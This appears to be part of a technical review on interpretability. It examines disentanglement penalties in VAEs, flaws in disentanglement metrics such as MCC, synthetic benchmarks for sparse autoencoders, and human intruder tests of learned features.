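Several variants encourage independence more strongly. β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a constant. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation (also called multi-information) of the drawn values. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the means towards a diagonal matrix.

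Locatello and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data, also tested six methods of this kind. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per combination, which produced more than 12,000 models.

The methods largely worked as intended, in that the total correlation of the drawn values generally fell as the penalty grew stronger. But people normally use the means rather than the draws as a VAE's representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose, except with DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means.

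Random draws can hide a correlation between the means of two latents. Suppose the two latents always have the same mean, which varies across images with variance 0.1, and each draw adds independent noise with variance 0.9. The means then have a correlation of 1, but the draws have a correlation of only 0.1.

Independent features were not reliably disentangled. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Training many models and keeping the best one would help, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify good models without the true factor labels. Reusing settings that had worked well on another data set did not solve the problem. They also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

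These results date from 2019 and concern small image models, so they don't establish how later methods perform. But they are direct evidence that a model can satisfy a proxy without achieving the goal the proxy stands for, in a setting where that goal was unusually well defined.

### Correlated factors

The factors in dSprites are independent by design, which makes it the most favourable kind of test for methods that optimise for independence. In real data, factors often depend on one another. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the scores used in this field, gives the example of fruit, where type and colour are different concepts but you can often guess the colour from the type.

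Requiring features to be independent can lead a method to mix correlated factors. Suppose height h and foot length f are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Then (h + f)/√2 and (f − h)/√2 are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The first measures overall size, and the second measures how big a person's feet are for their height. Both make some sense, but neither is height or foot length.

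*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. Suppose the true factors are dependent, but a smooth, reversible transformation can turn them into independent latents. Then a model that assumes independent latents must mix the factors to match the data perfectly. A disentangled model would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large ones, so it would fit the data worse.

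They then trained 4,260 models, most of them with the six methods Locatello and colleagues had used. In one experiment, they made object size depend on viewing angle in Shapes3D, a set of images of coloured objects in a room. They trained 180 models with the strongest dependence. Even the one that scored best on a common disentanglement metric used two latents that each mixed size with angle. One latent followed the line along which size and angle varied together, and the other ran across that line.

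To measure this, Träuble and colleagues gave higher scores to pairs of factors that were harder to separate. Size and angle scored 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the uncorrelated pairs. When the researchers removed the dependence between size and angle, the pair scored 0.08. The effect was weaker on the other data. In dSprites, for example, a correlated pair scored 0.17 and the uncorrelated pairs 0.13. Standard metrics averaged over all factors didn't reveal the problem, because most factors were still well separated.

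A linear correction of the two mixed latents using 100 labelled images fixed much of the problem, reducing the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The correction failed in some settings, including those where a factor such as colour had no natural order. Träuble and colleagues also trained models without labels, using pairs of images that differed in a single, unspecified factor. These models often reached a perfect disentanglement score despite strong correlations.

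These findings weaken the case for using independence as a proxy for meaningful features in language models. An objective that penalizes every dependence between topic, grammar and tone may split them into combinations that nobody would think to label.

### Faults in disentanglement scores

These experiments rely on scores that compare latents with the true factors, but the scores are imperfect and can disagree. Locatello and colleagues found that most of their six metrics agreed strongly on dSprites but only mildly on some other data sets. The longer version of their study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the metrics differ systematically in what they count as disentangled. Carbonneau and colleagues add that two metrics can be correlated overall and still select different models.

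Some entangled representations even get perfect scores. The FactorVAE metric holds one factor fixed, lets the others vary, and records which latent varies least relative to its usual variance. The score is high if that latent reveals which factor was fixed. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed three latents from three independent factors z₁, z₂ and z₃:

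- c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

Every latent mixes all three factors in similar proportions. But fixing z₁ leaves c₁ with 62% of its usual variance and the other two latents with about 76%, so the lower variance of c₁ shows that z₁ was the fixed factor. In the same way, c₂ identifies z₂ and c₃ identifies z₃, so the representation scores 1.

Other scores miss information that several latents hold jointly. In the example of French and English sentences, neither the language s₁ nor the product t predicts whether a sentence is a question, but together they determine it. If a representation has three latents, s₁, s₂ and t, a score computed on one latent at a time would indicate that only s₂ contains the sentence type.

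Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, test whether information about a factor is spread across several latents by removing the latent that best matches the factor and predicting the factor from the rest. They also match each factor to a different latent, because older metrics could match two factors to the same one. On Shapes3D, a small neural network that used all latents of a β-VAE predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Removing the matched latent lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. The matched latent on its own scored 20% after a correction for guessing, so most of the information was spread across several latents.

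To check their metrics, Mahon and colleagues measured how well a classifier trained on the representations recognised new combinations of familiar properties, such as a yellow circle after training on yellow squares and blue circles. Their score for single latents correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on this task, compared with 0.57 for the best older metric. The advantage is less impressive on Shapes3D alone, where the best older metric reached 0.82. Mahon and colleagues considered the other two data sets uninformative by themselves because accuracy on them was close to chance.

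More recent work finds similar faults in the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a metric also common in research on SAEs. MCC pairs each factor with a different latent so that the correlations within pairs are as high as possible, then averages their absolute values. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that MCC can approach 1 for an entangled representation if the factors are highly correlated with each other.

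Correlated factors can raise the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of an entangled representation, because a latent can predict a factor by tracking something correlated with it. For example, the latents 3z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ + 3z₂ have an MCC of 0.83 if the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent. If z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.98, even though the latents mix the factors just as much as before. In experiments with correlated factors, the MCC of entangled representations rose as high as 0.97.

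MCC also does not account for missing factors, because it averages only over matched pairs. A representation that kept one factor and dropped all the others still scored 1. Random numbers can also score well if there are few samples, since the largest of many accidental correlations may be high. With half as many latents as samples, noise reached 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once there is more than about one latent for every ten samples. A study of a language model with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred texts would easily exceed that limit.

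MCC can also score a good representation too low. An angle, for instance, may be easier to represent by its sine and cosine than by a single number that jumps from 360 degrees to 0. MCC gives the sine and cosine a lower score because no single latent determines the angle. The most robust score in these tests was R², which measures how well a linear model predicts the factors from all latents together. But rotating the latents doesn't change R², so it can't test whether individual latents are meaningful.

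Many of these faults raise the scores of entangled models, so the VAEs may have been less disentangled than their scores suggested. The faults therefore don't justify using independence as a proxy. But a noisy score could hide a modest relation between a proxy and real disentanglement, so the failure to find good models without labels is weaker evidence than the theorem behind it.

### Equal sparsity and reconstruction, different features

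Tests of sparsity usually start from the superposition hypothesis. Researchers choose a list of feature directions, switch a few features on at random, add up their directions, and train an SAE on the sums. They can then check whether the SAE's directions match the original list.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a demanding test of this kind. The data had 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a space of only 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the average number active. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction would rarely exceed about 0.4 with any of the features, so matches above 0.8 are not due to chance.

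When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which a researcher who didn't know the true features might have accepted as a reasonable reconstruction.

In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to an SAE's average reconstruction error.

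| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

This is strong evidence against judging SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction alone. In the version with unequal frequencies, the four SAEs had the same target L0 and nearly the same explained variance, yet one recovered about five times as many features as the rest.

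Why TopK did better is less clear. The paper suggests that its strict limit for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK's limit on the average. This is plausible but somewhat surprising, because the true number of active features wasn't fixed at 20. When all features were equally frequent, the number varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which BatchTopK, unlike TopK, could in principle accommodate.

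### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Real features are seldom independent, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial data set whose features depend on one another. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at once. Before adjustments for the feature hierarchy, the chance that a feature is active ranges from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest.

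The hierarchy consists of 128 trees of 85 features each. Each tree has one general feature at the top, and every feature above the bottom level has four more specific ones directly below it. A specific feature can be active only if the feature above it is, and at most one of the four features below the same parent can be active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" would both require "animal" but could not be active together. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

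To make features occur together more or less often than they would by chance, the generator draws weakly correlated, normally distributed numbers, one for each feature. It switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold set to give that feature its intended frequency.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on these data. An SAE of this size can't represent every feature, which they consider realistic because language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents.

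They use two main scores to compare the SAE with the truth. The first, which Chanin calls GT-MCC, compares directions. If wⱼ is the direction of latent j and dᵢ the direction of feature i, both of length 1, the score is

GT-MCC = (1/m) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the best one-to-one matching of latents and features, and m is the number of matched pairs. Random directions would score roughly 0.15 on this data set instead of 0. The score compares directions instead of activity, so correlations between features don't inflate it in the way Joshi and colleagues describe. Like their MCC, however, it averages only over matched pairs, so the 12,288 features without a latent don't lower it.

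GT-F1 measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. A latent's precision is the share of its firings where its matching feature is present, and its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. Its F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and GT-F1 is the average F1 score over latents.

Feature absorption shows why both cosine and F1 are useful. In the earlier example, the "mammal" latent had the correct direction but missed one mammal text in ten, so its cosine was 1 and its F1 was 0.95. The "pig" latent fired on exactly the right texts, but its direction had a cosine of only 0.71 with the true one.

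Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values between 15 and 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for both directions and firing, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but had poor scores. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. This lets them reduce reconstruction error by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

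No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Similar patterns occur with real language models, where Matryoshka SAEs also do well on semantic tests despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. This agreement makes the artificial data more credible, though it covers only broad differences between SAE designs. Chanin later used the same data to check whether the scores in Karvonen and colleagues' suite reflect how well SAEs recover the true features.

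### The wrong number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the data have a correct L0, and that an SAE learns the wrong features if its L0 is too far from that value. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a matter of preference, with lower values giving simpler explanations and higher values giving more accurate reconstructions.

Their simplest experiment uses five features with perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, which gives a true L0 of 2. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in a positive component of the first. When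 the first feature instead tended to be inactive when the others were active, their latents mixed in a negative component of it.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language, because most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". A person reading the latent's top examples might not notice this, but the latent would respond less strongly to a text that mentioned both French poetry and Harry Potter.

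A small calculation shows why optimizing for reconstruction can produce this mixing. Let a and b be perpendicular features that always have strength 1 when present, and suppose half of all inputs with b also contain a. A simplified SAE can use only one latent per input and has no constant vector. With the correct latents, it misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error on inputs with b is 0.5. If the b latent's direction is tilted 32 degrees towards a, the SAE reconstructs b alone less accurately but a and b together much more accurately. The average error falls to 0.19, so the incorrect latent is better by the SAE's objective.

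This happens if the features sometimes occur together and the SAE has too few active latents to represent both. Unlike feature absorption, it doesn't require one feature to imply another.

The effect persisted in a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs, whose features were incorrect, explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE with the true directions. A researcher who compared them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the true features.

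An L0 that was too high also produced mixed features. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Some mixing makes sense when too many latents are active, because a looser limit on activity makes the learned features depend more on reconstruction, which can't distinguish the true axes from rotated ones.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to estimate it from the SAE alone. Most features are absent from any given input, so if each latent's direction matches a single feature, most latents should barely overlap with the activation. Mixed latents overlap with many activations because each contains parts of several features.

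Their score is calculated in three steps:

1. Subtract the SAE's constant vector from each activation and compute its overlap (the dot product) with every latent's direction.
2. Sort all these values across a batch of b inputs from highest to lowest.
3. Take the value at position n × b, where n is somewhat larger than any plausible L0.

A low score means that latents outside the top n for each input have little overlap with the activations on average. In the experiment with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. It changed little just above 11, so an L0 that is too low is easier to detect than one that is slightly too high. The average similarity between the latents' directions also worked as a guide to the true L0.

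They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. On Gemma-2-2b, the L0 their score selected coincided with the best results in sparse probing, which tests latents against labelled concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

The match with sparse probing is encouraging because the score uses no labels. But it shows only that this L0 was a good choice for the concepts tested. In the artificial data, all feature directions are perpendicular, so an activation has no overlap with features it doesn't contain. Under superposition, even a perfectly learned latent would overlap with activations that don't contain its feature, so the lowest score may not identify a true L0.

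If they are right, maximising sparsity is a poor objective. Reducing L0 would make features more meaningful only until it reached the number of features that are really active. Reducing it further would make them less meaningful. Even the correct L0 doesn't ensure that an SAE recovers the features, since three of the four SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had it and still recovered few.

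### How the chosen assumptions affect the answer

The designer of an artificial data set decides how crowded the features are, how often they occur and how they depend on one another. These choices can change which method looks best.

| Data set | Features | Dimensions | Active on average | Dependence between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | None |
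| *Sparse but Wrong*, larger experiment | 50 | 100 | 11 | Random correlations |
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | Trees and correlations |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered no more features than BatchTopK SAEs when the features were independent, but they did better on SynthSAEBench-16k. Their training encourages them to learn general features before specific ones, which should help on data with a hierarchy. They may therefore suit language, but only to the extent that a language model organises its features in a similar way.

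Crowding also matters because active features interfere with the readings of absent ones. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so with 20 features active, the interference on an absent feature is typically about 0.45 times the strength of a real one. With 3,200 features, dozens of absent ones would give readings as strong as a typical present one. On SynthSAEBench-16k, the typical interference is only about 0.21, and such false readings would be very rare. The poor results in the crowded test may partly reflect a harder problem than SAEs face in practice. In the same paper's tests on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, between 80 and 320 latents were active for 2,304 dimensions, or 3% to 14%, compared with 20% in the artificial test. Nobody knows how closely those numbers match the model's true features.

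All three data sets also assume that features are fixed directions that add together, which excludes cases such as the circular features that Michaud and colleagues studied. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a "controlled lower-bound test", meaning that an SAE that fails under assumptions designed to suit it is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This is a sensible way to use artificial data, as long as the data aren't harder than real activations in some other respect. Success on the test is much weaker evidence about how an SAE will do on a real model, because the model may not satisfy the assumptions.

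Artificial features also have no meaning, so experiments on them can test whether a method recovers the true features but not whether it finds meaningful ones. Feature 1,347 of SynthSAEBench-16k, for example, is a random direction, with nothing for a person to recognise or a language model to describe.

Image data come closer to testing meaning because people can name shape and colour, but someone still has to choose the factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that one could describe a rectangle by its length and width or by its diagonal and width. A representation perfectly disentangled for one pair would be entangled for the other.

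Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. A representation that contained only temperature and current would lose no information, though an engineer might still want a latent for voltage. Joshi and colleagues argue that either description can be correct, depending on the task. None of the scores they tested could detect that a missing factor was redundant when it depended on several others.

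## Human judgments of learned features

Researchers can only find out whether a feature in real data means anything to people by asking them. People who expect a theme in a list of words can usually think of one, so most studies give them a task with a right answer rather than just asking for their opinion.

### The intruder test

Suppose the four words with the highest values on one dimension of a set of word vectors are "violin", "cello", "trumpet" and "flute". A researcher adds a word with a low value, such as "gravel", shuffles the five and asks a judge which doesn't belong. Most people would pick "gravel". If the top four had been "violin", "Tuesday", "copper" and "argue", the judge would have to guess, and would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy well above 20% over many judgments means the top words share something people can see. Doshi-Velez and Kim class this test as a form of simulation,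 because the judge has to tell a model's real output from a corrupted version of it.

Lucky guesses inflate accuracy. If people always find the intruder when a dimension is coherent and otherwise guess, with a 0.2 chance of being right, then an accuracy of p means that the share of coherent dimensions is (p − 0.2)/0.8. At 60% accuracy, half the dimensions would be coherent.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Judges saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, so a random guess would find the intruder one time in six. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so that judges wouldn't reject it just because it was an unusual word.

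Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged each item. At the time, researchers usually ranked topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it hasn't seen. The correlated topic model, which lets topics occur together more or less often than chance, usually had the best likelihood, but its topics got the worst scores from the workers. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower human scores.

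Held-out likelihood had the same role for topic models as reconstruction error has for SAEs. The result is an early and fairly large demonstration that such a score can improve while the learned features become less interpretable to people.

Part of the gap may come from the test itself, though. Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated topic model scores lower because an intruder can come from a topic closely related to the one being tested. A judge might then miss the intruder even if both topics made sense.

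People can also agree with one another but not with the model. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had assigned it to the topic. The workers saw a political theme that differed slightly from the one the model had learned.

### Sparse word vectors

Before SAEs, researchers used the intruder test to check whether sparsity makes word vectors easier to understand. Murphy and colleagues applied it to sparse word vectors in 2012, and Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues followed in 2015 with *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*. Faruqui's team started from four sets of ordinary word vectors with between 48 and 300 numbers per word. They converted these into vectors 10 or 20 times as long, using an L1 penalty to push more than 90% of the values to zero.

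The test used the 25 dimensions in each set whose values varied most, which gave 100 items for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges answered every item. Their average accuracy was 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse vectors, and each judge did better on the sparse ones. In one set, the top words for an original dimension included "combat", "guard", "honor", "bow" and "trim", while those for a sparse dimension included "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief".

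This is evidence for sparsity, but it is weaker than the 14-point difference makes it look. If the three answers to an item count as one observation, the difference is only about two standard errors. The selection of dimensions was also uneven. In the smallest set, 25 dimensions were about half of the original 48 but less than 3% of the 960 sparse ones. This favoured the sparse vectors if the dimensions that vary most are also the easiest to understand.

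The sparse vectors were also much longer than the originals, and the judges saw no long vectors that weren't sparse. Faruqui and colleagues built sparse vectors of the original length too, which did worse than the long ones on practical tasks such as classifying texts. But they didn't show those vectors to the judges, so we can't separate the effects of sparsity and length in the human result.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives a psychological reason to expect sparsity to make features more meaningful. When people list the properties of a thing, they name only a few and rarely mention what it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges but wouldn't mention the absence of the Statue of Liberty. This is an argument for vectors that are both sparse and non-negative.

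SPINE is an autoencoder that turns each 300-dimensional word vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Its loss has a reconstruction term and two sparsity terms. One penalises a unit if its average value over all words exceeds 0.15. A unit with the value 0.15 for every word would incur no penalty from this term despite not being sparse, so the other term sums z(1 − z) over all values z, which is zero when z is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5.

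In a large crowdsourced intruder test, Subramanian and colleagues found SPINE's dimensions much more interpretable than those of the original GloVe and word2vec vectors. The improvement can't be attributed to sparsity alone, because they chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score of how well a dimension's top words go together. Earlier research had found that this score correlates with human judgment, so they had partly selected SPINE for something close to the quality that the judges later tested.

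During model selection, higher coherence came with higher reconstruction error, so Subramanian and colleagues had to cap the error and pick the most coherent model below the cap. At a given level of error, an ordinary L1 penalty gave less coherent dimensions than their own two terms. An L1 penalty doesn't depend on how the non-zero values are spread over the units, so it is the same whether one unit is active for every word or two units are each active for half the words. The form of the sparsity term therefore affected coherence, at least as measured by the automatic score.

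Small changes to the intrusion test can change what it measures. In *Word Equations* (2020), judges took a five-word version with and without the dimension's label as a hint. With the hint, they did significantly better on the paper's vectors than on a sparse-coding baseline. A good label makes the intruder easier to find, so scores with the hint partly measure the quality of the label.

### Independent components

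ICA allows a cleaner comparison because it rotates and rescales the original vectors without adding dimensions. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) applied it to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors trained mostly on news and parliamentary records. It tested both ends of every dimension, since either the words with the highest values or those with the lowest might share a theme. This gave 1,024 items each for the original dimensions and the independent components, with three annotators for each item. The intruder came from the top tenth of words on another component.

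The annotators found the intruder 31% of the time for the original dimensions and 42% for the independent components. All three picked the right word for 190 of the component items and the same wrong word for 82, compared with 90 and 120 for the original dimensions.

The highest realistic score was well below 100%, so 42% is better than it looks. Roughly 70% of the components had a clear group of words at one end only, and the rest looked like noise. Musil and Mareček therefore put the limit at about 50%. It is nearer 60%, because judges would also guess right on a fifth of the items from the meaningless ends. With either limit, the 11-point gain is a good part of the available range.

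They also gave the test to language models. GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 46% of the ICA items, 28% of the word2vec items and 27% of the items from principal component analysis. GPT-4 reached 51% on ICA and 27% on word2vec. Principal components are exactly as uncorrelated as independent ones, so decorrelation can't account for ICA's advantage, and by itself it gave no improvement over the original word2vec dimensions. This agrees with the mathematics, since decorrelation leaves the rotation undetermined. But no person judged the principal components, so this evidence depends on GPT-3.5.

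The human and machine percentages aren't directly comparable. GPT-3.5 tended to favour certain positions in the list, so Musil and Mareček repeated each item five times with the words rotated and required at least three right answers. A judge guessing at random each time would pass only 6% of items under this rule, compared with 20% if each item were asked once.

With real text, ICA can't make its components fully independent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) studied the dependence that remains. They rescaled each component to mean 0 and variance 1 and averaged sᵢ²sⱼ² over all words, where sᵢ is a word's value on component i. The result is 1 if components i and j are independent. It would be 0 for the rotated pair in the earlier example of French questions, where either u or v is always zero.

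In 300-dimensional word vectors, a component with the top words "dishes", "sauce" and "fried" had a dependence value of 1.93 with a component for beer and 0.99 with one whose top words were "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher". To test the pattern more widely, Oyama and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to each of 100 others. One option was the component with the strongest remaining dependence, and the other came at random from the 30% with the least. The model chose the dependent one in 69% of 200 comparisons and the random one in 27%. When they used the fifth most dependent component instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

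Some of the dependence that remains between ICA components comes from what the words mean. "Demeter" and "Hera", for example, have high values on both a component for Greece and a component for goddesses. Making these two components independent would mean changing at least one of them, though both already make sense. This counts against treating full independence as the ideal. It doesn't show that ICA should have aimed for less independence, since its components were more coherent than the original dimensions. Independence still seems useful for choosing a rotation. The judge was again a language model, and Oyama and colleagues tested only one type of word vector.

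### Controlling a model with its latents

An intruder test examines one dimension at a time, but someone who understands a whole representation should also be able to use its dimensions together. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants control a model that generates images or curves, using a separate slider or set of buttons for each latent. They see the model's current output beside a target produced by the same model, and adjust the controls until the two match closely enough.

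The first experiment used the dSprites images and Sinelines, a set of curves that each add a sine wave to a straight line. For both data sets, Ross and colleagues compared three models with five latents each. The first had one latent for each true factor, such as the size of the shape or the slope of the line. The second was a plain autoencoder, whose latents mixed the factors heavily. The third was a VAE, which was partly disentangled.

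Ross and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Mechanical Turk, 15 for each combination of data set and task. Each worker used all three models. In the slider task, workers had to reach 90% agreement with the target and could skip a question after 30 seconds. The researchers recorded the share of questions solved, the time taken, the distance the sliders moved and how hard workers found the task. They also added up the squared difference between output and target over the whole attempt, so workers who moved far from the target had a high accumulated error.

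| Data and model | Disentanglement score | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) | Accumulated error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 | 56 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 | 60 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 24 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 | 164 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 | 60 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 52 |

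The share of questions solved rose with the disentanglement score on both data sets. The accumulated error tracked the score less consistently, since the VAE did no better than the autoencoder on dSprites. Still, every measure in the table distinguished the true factors from the autoencoder.

Other workers did a simpler task of the kind more common in interpretability research. They saw an output and judged whether one hidden latent was low, medium or high, using example outputs on the screen. This task didn't reliably distinguish between the models. On Sinelines, workers who saw grouped examples were right 81% of the time for the entangled autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors.

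Interviews with a few participants who thought aloud showed why. They matched the output to the examples by eye and didn't need to know what the latent meant. One found hypotheses about its meaning irrelevant to the decision. The autoencoder's "high" and "low" examples were sometimes so uniform that matching them was trivial. Some true factors, by contrast, were almost impossible to judge from still pictures. A rotation near 0 degrees looks the same as one near 360, although the first counts as low and the second as high. The frequency of a sine wave is hard to see if the wave is nearly flat.

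The slider task mostly avoids these problems because participants have to produce the output themselves and see immediately whether each movement helps. Participants who understood the latents could often set each slider once because they knew which way to move it, while the others nudged one slider after another and watched the percentage of agreement. Nudging sometimes worked, but it was slow, so it affected both the completion rate and the error.

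Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose true factors nobody knows. 105 workers took part, 15 for each model. With five continuous latents, workers solved 38% of the questions for the plain autoencoder, 40% for the VAE and 62% for β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between latents. They solved 73% for a version of β-TCVAE that also learned from digit labels and had an extra control for choosing the digit.

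A penalty on dependence may well have helped people, but the evidence is modest. With 15 workers per model, the gap between 38% and 62% corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, far above the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set to allow for their 435 statistical tests. β-TCVAE had a lower median accumulated error than the autoencoder, but not a lower average. The one model that had labels did best, which fits the finding by Locatello and colleagues that independence alone doesn't identify the right factors.

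Another explanation, though at most a partial one, is that β-TCVAE produces a smaller variety of images, so random movements hit the target more often. It had the highest reconstruction error of the models measured, which fits this explanation, but the version with labels reconstructed digits more accurately and was still easier to use. The plain autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest completion rate, so choosing among these models by reconstruction error would have meant picking the one that people could control least.

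Ross and colleagues excluded workers who solved none of the seven MNIST questions, which probably makes the differences between models look smaller than they were. With ten latents, this and other checks left 88% of the workers for the model with labels but only 42% for the plain autoencoder, so the autoencoder's average comes from the people who did best with it.

The task is hard to apply to language models. It requires latents that a model can render visually, and few enough of them to fit on a screen. A typical SAE has thousands of latents, too many for a person to work through.

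### Latents of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have returned to the intruder test for SAEs. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used short passages of text instead of words. Judges saw five passages of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The latent fired on four of them, and the researchers marked the tokens where it fired. It didn't fire on the fifth, the intruder, so they marked random tokens there. They deliberately avoided written descriptions of the latent, because a person may recognise a pattern without being able to put it into a short sentence.

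The SAEs came from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and allowed 32 active latents at a time. Paulo and Belrose judged the items themselves, usually 10 to 20 for each of 56 latents, and found the intruder 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

| Study | What the judges saw | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
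|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Original word vectors, dimensions that vary most | 57% | 46% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Sparse word vectors, dimensions that vary most | 71% | 64% |
| Musil and Mareček | Original word vectors, both ends of every dimension | 31% | 14% |
| Musil and Mareček | Independent components, both ends of every component | 42% | 27% |
| Paulo and Belrose | SAE latents, passages of text | 65% | 56% |

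These scores can only be compared reliably within a study. Original word vectors scored 57% in one study and 31% in another, and that difference is larger than the effect of either sparsity or independence. The studies used different vectors, judges and ways of choosing dimensions, and testing the meaningless end of a dimension is bound to lower the average. The table therefore can't show that SAEs produce more coherent features than ICA.

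Paulo and Belrose's study also didn't include a comparison group, such as the model's individual neurons, a different decomposition or an untrained SAE. The result shows that many latents have a pattern that people can recognise, but not how much of this is due to sparsity. A high score doesn't mean that a latent represents anything subtle, since a latent that fires only on the word "the" would pass the test easily.

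The study is more informative about whether a language model can replace the human judge. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores for the 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This is high, given that a human score based on ten items has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. The people usually did better than Claude, so Claude probably wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for them to see.

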